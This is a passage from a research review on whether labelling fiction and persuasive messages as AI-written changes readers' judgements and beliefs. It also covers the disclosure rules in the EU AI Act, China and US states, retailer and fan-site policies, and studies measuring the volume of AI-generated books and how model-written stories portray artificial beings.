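The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, and ratings of authenticity and literary merit were among those that fell the most. But participants offered about 18 cents and a little under two and a half minutes of work for the ending whether or not they saw the label, and both groups had spent almost the same time reading. The label is unlikely to have reduced either offer by more than 0.18 standard deviations. About 37 per cent of participants said they would pay more for a human author's work. Among them, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but offered about the same money for the ending.

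By that point everyone had read half the story, so the experiment can't show how many people would skip a story because of its label. Readers who saw the AI label were slightly less likely, by 6.6 percentage points, to remember which character had said a particular line. They may have read for just as long but less closely, which could matter for persuasion.

### Policy messages that persuade under any label

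To measure persuasion directly, Gallegos and colleagues asked 1,601 Americans in July 2024 how much they supported one of four little-discussed policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Participants then read a message GPT-4o had written in favour of the policy and answered again. Some were told that the message came from "an expert AI model", some that a human policy expert had written it, and some were not told who wrote it.

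The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. Nearly everyone believed the label, including 89 per cent of those given the false human label. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, with an uncertainty range from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. It rose 0.11 points more with the AI label than with no label, with a range from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more.

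So the AI label could have removed up to about 30 per cent of the messages' effect compared with a human label, but no more than about 18 per cent compared with no label. Gallegos and colleagues point out that the second comparison is the better guide to what a labelling law would do, because human-written text would normally carry no label. Most experiments on fiction leave that comparison out.

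Chu and Liu, by contrast, found that readers agreed less with stories labelled as AI-written than with stories labelled as human-written. The two results may be closer than they look, because the estimate for policy messages also leaned towards the human label. Among people who believed the label they saw, that gap grew to 1.82 points and narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Stories against arguments

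An argument built on evidence can persuade no matter who presents it, but a story depends more on the reader's willingness to go along with it. The messages in the policy experiment relied on evidence and expert endorsements, and Gallegos and colleagues expect that an AI label would weaken personal, human-sounding appeals more.

Research on empathy fits this account. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* found that readers empathized more with human-written stories than with ChatGPT's, and that the gap grew from 0.24 to 0.60 standard deviations when readers knew whether a person or ChatGPT had written the story. Stories that ChatGPT wrote in response to the reader's own story also lost their advantage when readers knew the source.

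The one direct test is less encouraging. Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) showed 199 people in Britain arguments of about 100 words on health, finance and politics, all written by GPT-4 (*Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*). Some arguments used statistics and others told a story, such as one about Maria, a teacher whose stomach trouble clears up after she takes an invented drug. The table shows how persuasive participants found them under each label, on a scale from 0 to 100.

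| Label | Health | Finance | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55.8 | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| AI trained on the subject | 57.3 | 55.0 | 61.7 |
| Average UK citizen | 71.2 | 62.7 | 66.5 |
| Human expert | 76.8 | 69.3 | 73.2 |

If AI labels damage stories more than arguments, the gap in scores between AI and human labels should be wider for stories. The health and finance results showed no reliable sign of this. In politics, the label's effect did depend on the form of the argument. When the supposed author was the specialised AI, statistics scored 74.3 and the story scored 46.9. Under the other labels, the two didn't differ reliably.

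However, each combination of label and form had only about 25 people. Participants also rated how likely a character in a dialogue was to be convinced, not whether they themselves were convinced. Someone could think that other people distrust AI and still be swayed by it.

Other experiments make the difference between stories and arguments even less clear. In *AI Disclosure in Strategic CSR Communication*, Buckley, Norman and colleagues (2025) gave 277 people either a story or a plain description of a company's good works. AI labels made the message and the company seem less transparent but did not change what people intended to do. Arguments do sometimes persuade less when people think they come from an AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Ballot and others in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model.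 Their belief in the theories fell more when they thought they were talking to a person.

### Topic, wording, sample and measure

Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, and people without firm opinions may accept information from any source. But the subject made little difference in Teigen and colleagues' results, where the gap between the plain AI label and the ordinary citizen was 15 points for health, 13 for finance and 12 for politics.

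The label's wording could matter more, although the table suggests that calling an AI an expert gains it little. What readers think the label means seems more important. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments on news headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, an "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by about 2.7 percentage points, less than a third of the effect of a "false" label. In the second, participants showed no extra scepticism when told that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. They were sceptical when told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, or when given no explanation of the label.

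In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) had 433 people in China read science posts, some headed with a red warning that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". The warning made true posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. The researchers had predicted the opposite for both.

The sample probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Raj and colleagues recruited from Prolific in the same period as Gallegos and colleagues and found a steady penalty. The difference between their results is easier to explain by what they measured. Raj and colleagues asked how good a text was, while Gallegos and colleagues measured how far it changed people's minds. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, likewise found that labels had limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. But the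 choice of measure can't explain Chu and Liu's result, because they measured beliefs too.

The difference between stories and arguments is the most plausible remaining explanation, mainly because an AI label lowers absorption and an argument can persuade without absorption, but this is far from proven. A good test would present the same case to readers as a short story and as an essay, with an AI label, a human label or no label, and measure their own views before and after.

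It is also unclear how much of a story's influence a label removes. The AI label in Messingschlager and Appel's first experiment lowered absorption by 0.56 points, nearly twice as much as Green and Brock's word search did. On that basis, a label could remove more than half of a story's effect on beliefs, but the loss would be small if absorption explains as little of that effect as Oschatz and Marker's results suggest. Chu and Liu's experiments suggest some loss, but nothing so far suggests that a label removes all of a story's influence.

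### When the story is about AI

An AI label can show readers that the author lacks experience of the subject, as with a love story by an author that has never been in love. If the story is about an AI that deserves its freedom, readers learn from the label that the author might have an interest in the outcome. They could dismiss such a story as self-serving, much as they would discount a tobacco company's novel that portrays smoking favorably, or they could take it as testimony, the nearest thing to a firsthand account. They seem most likely to take it as testimony when an AI narrates in the first person, because the label then makes author and narrator look like the same being.

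Abel and Johnson's experiment comes closest to testing this, since their story is about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. When the story stopped, readers guessed what he would do. Those who thought ChatGPT had written it were 8.5 percentage points more likely to expect him to use AI for his own novel, and they expected him to be happier with the result. Abel and Johnson describe the change that readers expected as self-serving. So some readers expect a pro-AI slant when they see the label, which is a form of persuasion knowledge. But the researchers didn't measure readers' opinions of AI, so the experiment can't show whether expecting a slant protected anyone from being persuaded. Readers who expect a slant and then find none might even trust the story more.

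There is less evidence for the testimony account. Messingschlager and Appel found that the label did less harm to robot stories than to contemporary ones, and they suggest that readers credited the AI with relevant experience. In an experiment by Spence and colleagues, a robot gathered as many signatures for robot rights as a human did. But Raj and colleagues found that the penalty was not consistently smaller for stories with robot characters.

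No published experiment appears to have tested how an AI label changes the effect of a story about AI on readers' views of AI. Such an experiment would need stories both for and against AI freedom. If readers suspect the AI of self-interest, the label should weaken a story for AI freedom but could strengthen one against it, because people tend to believe witnesses who speak against their own interests. If readers instead treat the stories as an AI's testimony, the label should help both, or at least hurt them less than it hurts a story about something else. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the label's effects on the two stories would take about 800 readers in each of four groups, twice as many per group as detecting an effect of that size on a single story.

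### Late labels and partial authorship

Many readers learn about a story's author only after reading it, from a note at the end or a news report. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) reproduced this situation with 261 people in Japan. Participants read short texts that GPT-4o had written, including passages from a novel and a science fiction story, and rated the author. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a given share of the text, from 0 to 100 per cent, highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the author again.

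The more of a text readers were told was AI-written, the less trustworthy, competent and likable they judged its author. The drop was largest for letters to friends. It was smaller for imaginative writing, though one reader of a piece described as 30 per cent AI said that, however skilful, "it doesn't feel heartfelt". Some readers who saw a figure of 0 per cent thought better of the author than before, so a "human-written" label may slightly improve readers' opinion of an author.

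All these ratings concern the author, and a reader can lose respect for a novelist but still believe what the novel led them to believe. To undo that change, readers would have to know which of their views the story had shaped, and most would not know that it had shaped any. When Williams-Ceci's team told people that the writing assistant they had just used was biased, their opinions did not move back. Labeling a story after people have read it may well be just as ineffective, though that is a guess based on a different task.

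The effect of an early label might also fade. If readers forget who wrote a story sooner than they forget the story, the story's influence could recover over the following weeks, as in the sleeper effect. An experiment would need to measure beliefs at least twice to test this.

The effect of telling readers that a person wrote a text with AI's help depends on the kind of text. Raj and colleagues found that readers told this about a story rated it about as low as those who thought an AI had written it alone, even when it was really an award-winning story by a human author. Altay and Gilardi found no penalty for headlines when readers knew that AI had only helped. Readers of fiction seem to care where the words came from, which doesn't determine whether a headline is accurate.

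*The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), which covered news, travel, health and jokes, found that people thought less of a creator who had supposedly used AI but judged the content the same. McGuire reports a similar pattern for creative work in *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*. An author who used a model for one chapter of a book therefore has a good deal to lose by admitting it, and little reason to expect credit for writing the rest without one.

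### What labels do to unlabelled stories

When some texts carry an AI label, readers may assume that a person wrote the rest. This idea comes from misinformation research, where marking some false news stories as false made unmarked false stories more believable. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* tested for a similar effect with AI images in political news posts, in two experiments with 11,044 people. When only some images had labels, people found the unlabelled ones more authentic. The labels also lowered belief in the posts they appeared on, even when the claims were true.

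The same could happen with fiction, though these experiments used images. In Gallegos and colleagues' study, each participant saw only one message. Among those shown no label, 39 per cent thought a person had written it, 31 per cent thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. On a website full of AI labels, more readers would probably assume that a person wrote an unlabelled text.

Labelling some AI-written stories could increase the influence of the rest enough to cancel out the benefit, as an invented example shows. Suppose a site carries 100 equally popular AI-written stories, and a label removes 20 per cent of a story's influence but adds 5 per cent to the influence of every AI-written story without one. If half of the stories have labels, their total influence falls by 7.5 per cent. If only 20 have labels, the total stays the same, and with fewer than 20 it rises slightly. The stories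 without labels would also tend to come from people with something to hide.

### Paid panels and the wider public

Almost all these experiments used people who take online surveys for money or volunteer for them. The average age in Messingschlager and Appel's German sample was under 28, and three quarters were women. Abel and Johnson matched their sample to the US population on age, race and gender, but its members may still think about AI differently from other Americans, as Pauketat and colleagues' comparison suggests Prolific users often do.

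An unusual sample distorts a label effect only if the label affects different people differently, and mostly it doesn't seem to. Attitudes to AI made no reliable difference to the label's effect in Messingschlager and Appel's second experiment, and neither did age, education or familiarity with AI in Abel and Johnson's. But Nakano and colleagues' participants were more forgiving if they knew more about AI, and the effects of Lin and Zhang's warning depended on how negatively readers viewed AI. In the policy experiment, older people responded an estimated 3.1 points worse to the AI label than to the human one. Age was the only one of five characteristics that mattered, and the evidence for it was weak. If the differences by age and knowledge of AI are real, labels would have a somewhat larger effect on the general public, which is older than most panels and less used to AI.

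Attention has the opposite effect, and probably matters more. Messingschlager and Appel prominently showed their American readers the author's identity, tested them on it, and showed it again to anyone who got it wrong. Fiction websites don't do this. People often miss or forget advertising disclosures, and a line of small print above a story is no more conspicuous. If only a third of readers take in a label, and it reduces the story's influence on them by 30 per cent, the story's average influence across all readers falls by 10 per cent.

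## Which disclosure rules cover AI-written fiction

As of December 2026, neither EU law nor the main US state laws on AI disclosure require authors to tell readers that a model wrote a short story. EU law does require AI companies to put a hidden machine-readable mark in the text, but readers may not be able to check for it. China requires authors to tell readers when the story is published online.

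### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets disclosure rules that have applied since 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the EU amended the Act through a regulation described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later but hardly changed the timetable for Article 50. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to start marking their output. That extension has now expired, so all of Article 50 is in force.

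The current wording in the European Commission's *Article 50* distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, which use them professionally. OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a publisher that generates text with it is a deployer.

Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule covers someone who asks a chatbot for a story, but not anyone who later reads the story elsewhere.

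Providers must also mark the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate, so that software can recognise them as artificial. This duty has no exception for fiction. It does not apply when a system only helps with standard editing or leaves the user's text substantially unchanged. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt grammar correction but not rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. A text that mixes human and AI passages still needs a mark. Translation is exempt, so a human-written novel that a model has translated into German can go unmarked.

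Deployers must label deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. If a deepfake belongs to an evidently artistic or fictional work, the label must not spoil the work, so a film-maker can put it in the credits. Written text can't be a deepfake, but an audiobook with a realistic synthetic voice might be. The label would then cover only the narration, even if AI also wrote the novel.

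The last relevant duty covers text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". Deployers must disclose that AI generated or manipulated such a text, unless it has been through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

### Whether the text duty covers a short story

The Commission's guidelines list "AI-generated fantasy novels" among the texts that need no label, but a self-published AI-written book on climate change needs one if nobody competent has reviewed it. The same claims would apparently need no label in a novel, although Green and Brock found that calling a story fiction did not reduce its influence.

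Some stories are harder to classify, such as one written to convince readers that AI systems deserve legal rights. The European Commission interprets "informing" to include communicating opinions, and it counts fundamental rights and scientific developments as possible matters of public interest, so such a story arguably communicates an opinion on a matter of public interest. When a deepfake is both creative and informative, the Commission treats it as informative, but it sets no such rule for text. Its fantasy-novel example suggests that the duty does not cover ordinary fiction. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

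People who write for fun are exempt. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a person becomes a deployer by using AI professionally, for example to earn money regularly. Websites that only host other people's stories are not deployers either, though the Commission encourages them to preserve any marks and labels. Providers and deployers that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

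### What the code of practice adds

Article 50 leaves the methods of marking and labeling open, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) specifies them for companies that choose to sign it. Providers that sign must put an invisible watermark in any plain text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, so the requirement covers almost any story. In formats that can carry metadata, such as PDFs and Word documents, they must also add a digitally signed record that AI generated the content.

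Signatories must provide a way to detect these marks. Watermarks are less reliable in plain text than in images, so the code lets companies restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as researchers, journalists and fact-checkers. An ordinary reader who suspects that AI wrote a story may therefore have no way to check. No notice has to appear beside the story either, because signatories must tell readers about the mark only when those readers try to verify the text.

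By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Amazon, xAI or DeepSeek. Companies that have not signed must still obey Article 50 and show in some other way that they do.

### China and the United States

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, explicitly cover text and make no exception for fiction. Services that generate text must add a visible notice, in the text or the interface around it, and record the text's origin in the file's metadata. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it. Platforms must check for the metadata and add their own notice, even if they find only traces that suggest AI generation. Users can ask for a copy without the visible notice, but they are then responsible for labelling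 it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months. The duty on users applies to online publication, so a printed book may not be covered.

California's AI Transparency Act is the closest American counterpart to the EU's marking rule. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026. The act requires large AI providers to put disclosures in images, video and audio, but not text.

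The state laws that cover text mostly concern conversations. An older California law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah requires businesses to tell customers who clearly ask that they are dealing with an AI. A published story doesn't converse with its readers, so these laws would not normally apply to it.

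### Retailers, fiction sites and human-authorship marks

The *Content Guidelines* for Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service, require authors to declare text that an AI tool created, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". Authors need not declare AI help with brainstorming or with editing text they wrote themselves.

This declaration goes only to Amazon and does not appear on a book's product page, according to ScribeCount's guide for authors, *KDP AI Content Policy*. When Amazon introduced the rule in 2023, it had no plans to identify AI-written books publicly, Publishers Weekly reported in *Amazon Issues New AI Guidelines for Its KDP Platform*. In *Amazon’s New Disclosure Policy for AI-Generated Book Content*, the US Authors Guild, which had pressed for safeguards, welcomed the rule as a "first step".

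Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared the live page with 94 archived copies and found the same wording throughout, despite claims that Amazon had tightened the rule. The 2026 change was a weekly limit of two new titles per format. Amazon (2025) clearly labels books translated by its own AI service, but it does not tell Kindle readers when AI wrote a book.

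Royal Road, which hosts web serials, introduced visible tags for AI-generated and AI-assisted stories. The organisation behind the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own said in 2023 that its rules allowed AI-generated works, and it left tagging to the people who post them. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld refuses AI-written submissions.

Certification schemes label books written by people instead of those written by AI. The Authors Guild launched its Human Authored mark in 2025, and Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026) reports that the union's almost 3,000 members can now use the label too. Members who use it may use AI only as an aid, for example in research and outlining. Belgian publishers are considering a similar mark. Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires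 disclosure.

Writers have a reason to seek a human-authorship mark, and the mark doesn't require anyone to disclose AI use. But many human authors will never apply for one, so readers can't infer much from its absence. Its reliability also depends largely on authors' honesty.

### Four hard cases

The table shows how the EU and Chinese rules would apply to four stories whose text a model generated. The California law on AI content would cover none of them.

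| Story | Hidden mark in the EU | Visible label in the EU | Visible label in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-published novel, lightly edited by its author | Yes | No | Yes, if online |
| Story that a reader requests from a chatbot | Yes | No, but the reader must know it is a chatbot | Yes, by default |
| Advocacy group's serial under an invented name | Yes | Probably not | Yes, if online |
| Magazine story that an editor has reviewed | Yes | No | Yes, if online |

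Whether a novel needs disclosure depends mostly on who wrote the prose. If a model wrote it and the author tidied it up, the author must tell Amazon, and the watermark may survive the editing, but readers still won't learn this. If the author wrote the book and a model corrected the grammar, neither Amazon nor EU law requires disclosure.

A person who asks a chatbot for a story knows that an AI wrote it, and EU law does not treat the story as published while only that person can see it. If they then post it on a fan site for fun, the duty to label it still doesn't apply, and other visitors may not know its source.

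The serial is harder to classify because the advocacy group is a professional user with an opinion to communicate. If a court decided that the serial informs the public, the group would have to give it an AI label or use the exception for reviewed text. The exception requires someone with relevant knowledge to review the substance and check the facts. The European Commission also expects the group to publish the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. If the serial counts simply as fiction, the group need not disclose its use of AI or who was behind the serial.

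The magazine story needs no label because it is fiction. Editorial review might also exempt it, but the Commission's conditions suit journalism better, since a fiction editor who improves the pacing has not checked any facts. Article 50 does not make the exception depend on whether the editor knew about the AI, so a magazine that wants to know has to ask its contributors.

### Whether the rules should cover fiction

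The EU justifies its disclosure duties partly by the need to prevent large-scale manipulation and to help people make informed decisions. Both reasons apply to a persuasive story as much as to an article. An exemption for fiction also gives anyone who wants to avoid a label a reason to turn an essay into a story. Readers may also have reasons unrelated to persuasion for wanting to know who wrote a novel, such as wanting to support human authors.

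One objection to mandatory labels is that the state should not tell novelists what to print on their books. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous political pamphlets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and a law that required labels on fiction would face a serious First Amendment challenge. EU lawmakers also had artistic freedom in mind when they relaxed the disclosure duty for deepfakes in creative works. But a label can preserve anonymity by saying that a model wrote the book without naming the person who used it.

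Mixed authorship is a more practical problem because existing rules already treat it differently. If an author drafts a chapter and has a model rewrite it in another style, Amazon's definition seems to class the result as AI-assisted text, which the author need not declare, while EU law requires the model's provider to mark it. Publishers have also never had to disclose ghostwriters. The romance novelist Coral Hart knows of authors who hire more than a dozen, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). A supporter of labels could reply that a dozen ghostwriters, unlike a single model, are unlikely to share one slant.

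Enforcement would depend mainly on authors' honesty, because detectors make mistakes and paraphrasing removes watermarks. *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study that found thousands of self-published books on Amazon that were at least half AI-generated. Because Amazon keeps authors' declarations private, outsiders can't tell how many of those authors complied with its rule.

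Authors also have strong reasons not to disclose AI use. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled its edition of Thélyson Orélien's disputed novel over undisclosed AI use. In the same article, Hart, who has written 370 novels with AI under 21 pen names since 2025, advises authors not to disclose it. A mandatory label would mostly stigmatize honest authors. However, if readers think less of a book because a model wrote it, that suggests they want to know.

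The simplest reform would be for Amazon to show readers the AI declarations it already collects from authors. Declaring AI use doesn't put readers off now, because they never see the declaration. If declarations were public and could reduce sales, more authors would probably lie. A public label would therefore need at least occasional checks, penalties for false declarations and a way to appeal, and it would still miss many books.

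On balance, the case for a law requiring all fiction to disclose AI use is weak while nobody can enforce it fairly. Voluntary or platform-run labels are easier to justify because a shop or website can try them, measure their effects and drop them more easily than a parliament can repeal a law.

### Naming the author or naming the sponsor

None of these labels covers a story's purpose. The EU code of practice states that a label indicates a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness, and that other laws, including the one on political advertising, apply in parallel.

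Those other laws come closer to giving readers of the advocacy serial the disclosure they would need. The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires sponsors to identify themselves. It can cover paid messages designed to influence legislation, whether a person or a model wrote them. If the group commissioned its serial to win votes for a bill on AI rights, the regulation might apply, although a court would have to decide whether a work of fiction counts as an advertisement. EU consumer law forbids companies from paying for editorial content that promotes their products without disclosing the payment. A campaign to make the public like AI more in general, without promoting a particular product or bill, could fall outside both laws.

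The guidelines on Article 50 ask for both kinds of disclosure in one situation, when an AI agent interacts with people. The agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the group used an agent to answer readers' comments under the serial, the agent would have to name the group, even if the serial did not.

Rules that require disclosing sponsors would apply equally to propaganda written by humans and by AI, and they would exempt a novelist who used a model for convenience. But they can't address unintended slant, because it has no sponsor.

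## How much AI-written fiction there is and what it says about AI

Few authors have to tell readers that a model wrote a story, so researchers can't count AI-written fiction directly. Instead, they run detectors on books for sale or study logs of what people ask chatbots to write. These methods mostly measure how many stories exist, but any effect on public opinion depends on how many people read them.

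### Stories that people request from chatbots

Some of the best evidence on private requests comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The Allen Institute for AI gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to people who let it publish their chats. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, used another model to sort the 573,453 English conversations. They found that users asked for fiction, defined broadly to include role play and erotica, in 34 per cent of them.

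Two per cent of the fiction users produced more than 80 per cent of the fiction conversations behind that figure. WildChat's English conversations came from roughly 10,000 people, so this group had at most about 200 members, averaging at least 750 conversations each. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1 per cent. A Washington Post analysis of 458 WildChat queries, which Willison (2024) summarises, put creative writing and role play at 21 per cent.

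About half of the fiction conversations involved fan fiction, and 27 per cent were sexually explicit. The most prolific user restarted nearly the same scene, with characters from a video game, thousands of times over several months. These categories don't show how many of the stories were about AI. The figures also can't be generalized to all chatbot users, because the service required no account and had looser usage limits than ChatGPT, which may have attracted people with unusual requests. No one knows how many of the stories reached anyone besides the user who requested them.

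### Books for sale

Amazon listed about 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month in early 2022 and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) ran a detector on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 ebooks. They counted a book as AI if the detector found any AI text in its preview. The AI share of new titles rose from almost nothing in 2022 to 30 per cent in 2023, 45 per cent in 2024 and more than 60 per cent during 2025. These figures cover all kinds of books, and releases grew fastest in mostly non-fiction categories such as travel, so the share for novels may well be lower.

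The AI books had an average of 5.9 customer ratings each, compared with 81.9 for the human-written books. AI books made up about 30 per cent of the sample, so these averages imply that they received only about 3 per cent of all ratings. Part of the gap arises because the human-written books were older on average and had more time to collect ratings. After adjusting for age and category, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that an AI book gets 61 per cent fewer ratings, though the gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

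In self-published genre fiction, the share of sales going to books with substantial AI text is closer to their share of titles. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, checked the full text of 14,419 randomly chosen ebooks, mainly romances, thrillers, fantasy and science fiction, and matched them to Amazon sales. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20 per cent of titles, 12.1 per cent of early sales and 10 per cent of the top 5 per cent of the sample by sales. Their share of sales grew from near zero in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026. Science fiction, where stories about AI are most likely to appear, was among the genres where these books gained top sales ranks fastest.

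But even a successful book reaches only a small share of the public. The highest-earning book with substantial AI text in that sample sold 80,431 copies, or about one for every 3,000 American adults. The novelist Coral Hart reportedly sold around 50,000 copies of more than 200 AI-assisted romances in a year, an average of at most 250 per title. AI-written books could reach a large part of the public only through thousands of titles with different readers, and most of those titles wouldn't be about AI.

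Supply figures can be a misleading guide to consumption, as music shows. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days, but they draw only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Up to 85 per cent of the streams of AI tracks were fraudulent in 2025. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be below half a per cent of all streams.

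| Market | AI share of supply | AI share of use |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon ebooks of all kinds, 2020–2025 | About 30% of sampled titles | About 3% of ratings |
| Self-published genre fiction, 2023–2026 | 20% of titles | 12.1% of early sales |
| Deezer | Over 50% of uploads on peak days | 1–3% of streams |

The gap for music is so wide partly because the table compares new uploads with listening across the whole catalogue, which includes decades of older songs. Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, while Amazon shows readers no AI label on books. So the gap between supply and use depends on platform policy as well as people's tastes. If Amazon adopted Deezer's policy, AI-written novels' share of sales might fall considerably.

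All the book figures depend on AI detectors. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of customer reviews, warns that the detectors' uneven accuracy makes precise estimates hard. As a rough check, Reimers and Waldfogel assumed that AI accounted for all the growth in releases since 2022 and got a similar AI share.

The same check would fail on fan-fiction sites. On Archive of Our Own, works based on the television series *Heated Rivalry* grew from about 300 in November 2025 to 4,500 within a month and eventually to more than 40,000, as Fansplaining's *Heated Rivalry is at the Center of Fanfic's AI Reckoning* reports. The series had drawn huge numbers of new fans, so the increase is weak evidence of how many stories came from a model. The site lets people decide whether to tag their work as AI-generated, so a count of tagged works gives only a minimum.

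### What models have written about artificial humans

The effect on public opinion also depends on how the stories portray AI. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) compares human and machine stories about artificial humans. In 2019, before chatbots could easily have written the stories for them, 250 Americans recruited online each continued a two-sentence opening in which a person creates an artificial human and either the creator or someone else falls in love with it. In March 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continued the same openings, 40 times each.

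The GPT stories were very similar, and some were nearly identical. Most were set in an invented futuristic city, where a brilliant scientist builds a humanoid that nobody can tell from a person. They routinely ended with a moral such as "love knows no boundaries", and most presented love between humans and humanoids as a sign of social progress. Beguš calls them "overwhelmingly techno-positive" because the romance rarely fails. Only the human writers wrote about loneliness, grief, or violence by and against the humanoids, and one described a war with robots.

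Human writers also disagreed more about what an artificial human is owed. In one story, the android copy of a dead woman hates being treated as less real than other people and wants to be "HER OWN". In another, an android wipes her own memory after the man who loved her dies, and his son's family renames her and uses her as a nanny. The first story leans towards AI autonomy, while the second presents the android as property, apparently without objection.

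These results suggest that a model doesn't have to repeat the old tradition of stories about murderous machines. But the openings set up a love story, so the results don't show what the same models would have written about a computer in charge of a power station. "Techno-positive" is also one scholar's reading of 80 stories by models that are now far out of date. Beguš analysed themes, gender, race, cultural influences and narrative skill, but didn't analyse AI rights or freedom from human control. Treating a humanoid as worthy of love implies that it deserves some moral consideration, but not that it should be free to leave.

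### How sameness can become a slant

If models repeat the same kinds of relationship and ending whatever they write about, their stories could favour one view of AI even without any tendency specific to AI. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (Nonaka and Perry, 2025) compared about 1,000 science fiction stories by four models with 168 human-written ones from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older, out-of-copyright books.

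Their program cut each story into about a hundred passages and rated the mood of each as positive or negative. Any two characters who appeared in the same passage had a tie, scored +1 if their shared passages were positive on balance and −1 if negative. The table shows the average tie per story and how much stories varied. The last column is a rough calculation from those two figures and assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

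| Author | Average tie | Standard deviation | Stories with mostly positive ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.21 | Over 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.25 | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.23 | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.21 | 86% |
| Human writers | −0.06 | 0.40 | 44% |

GPT-4o mini's stories are only moderately positive on average, but they vary so little that about six in seven lean positive. Someone who read ten of the human-written stories would probably find a mixture of friendly and hostile worlds, while ten stories by any of the models would nearly all be friendly. A robot character in a model's story will probably be on good terms with the people around it.

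That last step is a guess, because Nonaka and Perry did not score robots separately. Their measure is also crude, since it would give two friends under attack a negative tie. Some of the difference may also be due to when the science fiction was written, rather than whether a person or a model wrote it.

Stories with friendly AI characters can also differ in what they imply about AI autonomy. A story can end happily because the robot wins its freedom or because it is content to serve, and readers might draw opposite conclusions from the two endings.

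Endings are another possible source of slant. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to compare the main characters of 4,400 stories by eight small or older models with those of 200 stories that people had posted on Reddit. The classifier judged each character on eight pairs of opposites, such as complex or simple. The typical human and machine characters differed only in whether the story settled their fate, which models usually did and most human writers did not. The models' characters were also more likely to change during the story, to fit a stereotype and to stand for an idea.

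A settled ending to a story about whether an AI deserves its freedom tends to answer that question for the reader. An AI character who stands for an idea could also lead readers to apply the answer to AI in general. But the models left about four in ten main characters unresolved in science fiction and fantasy, more than in their other work. Their tendency to resolve characters was also inconsistent. When Brei and colleagues generated stories repeatedly from the same prompts, only 3 per cent of the prompts gave the same result on this point every time.

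*StoryScope* (2026), the study of more than 50,000 AI stories behind the report on tidy plots described earlier, found that narrative choices alone could distinguish AI fiction from human fiction after the researchers removed differences in style. Asking a model for livelier prose may therefore leave its plots just as uniform.

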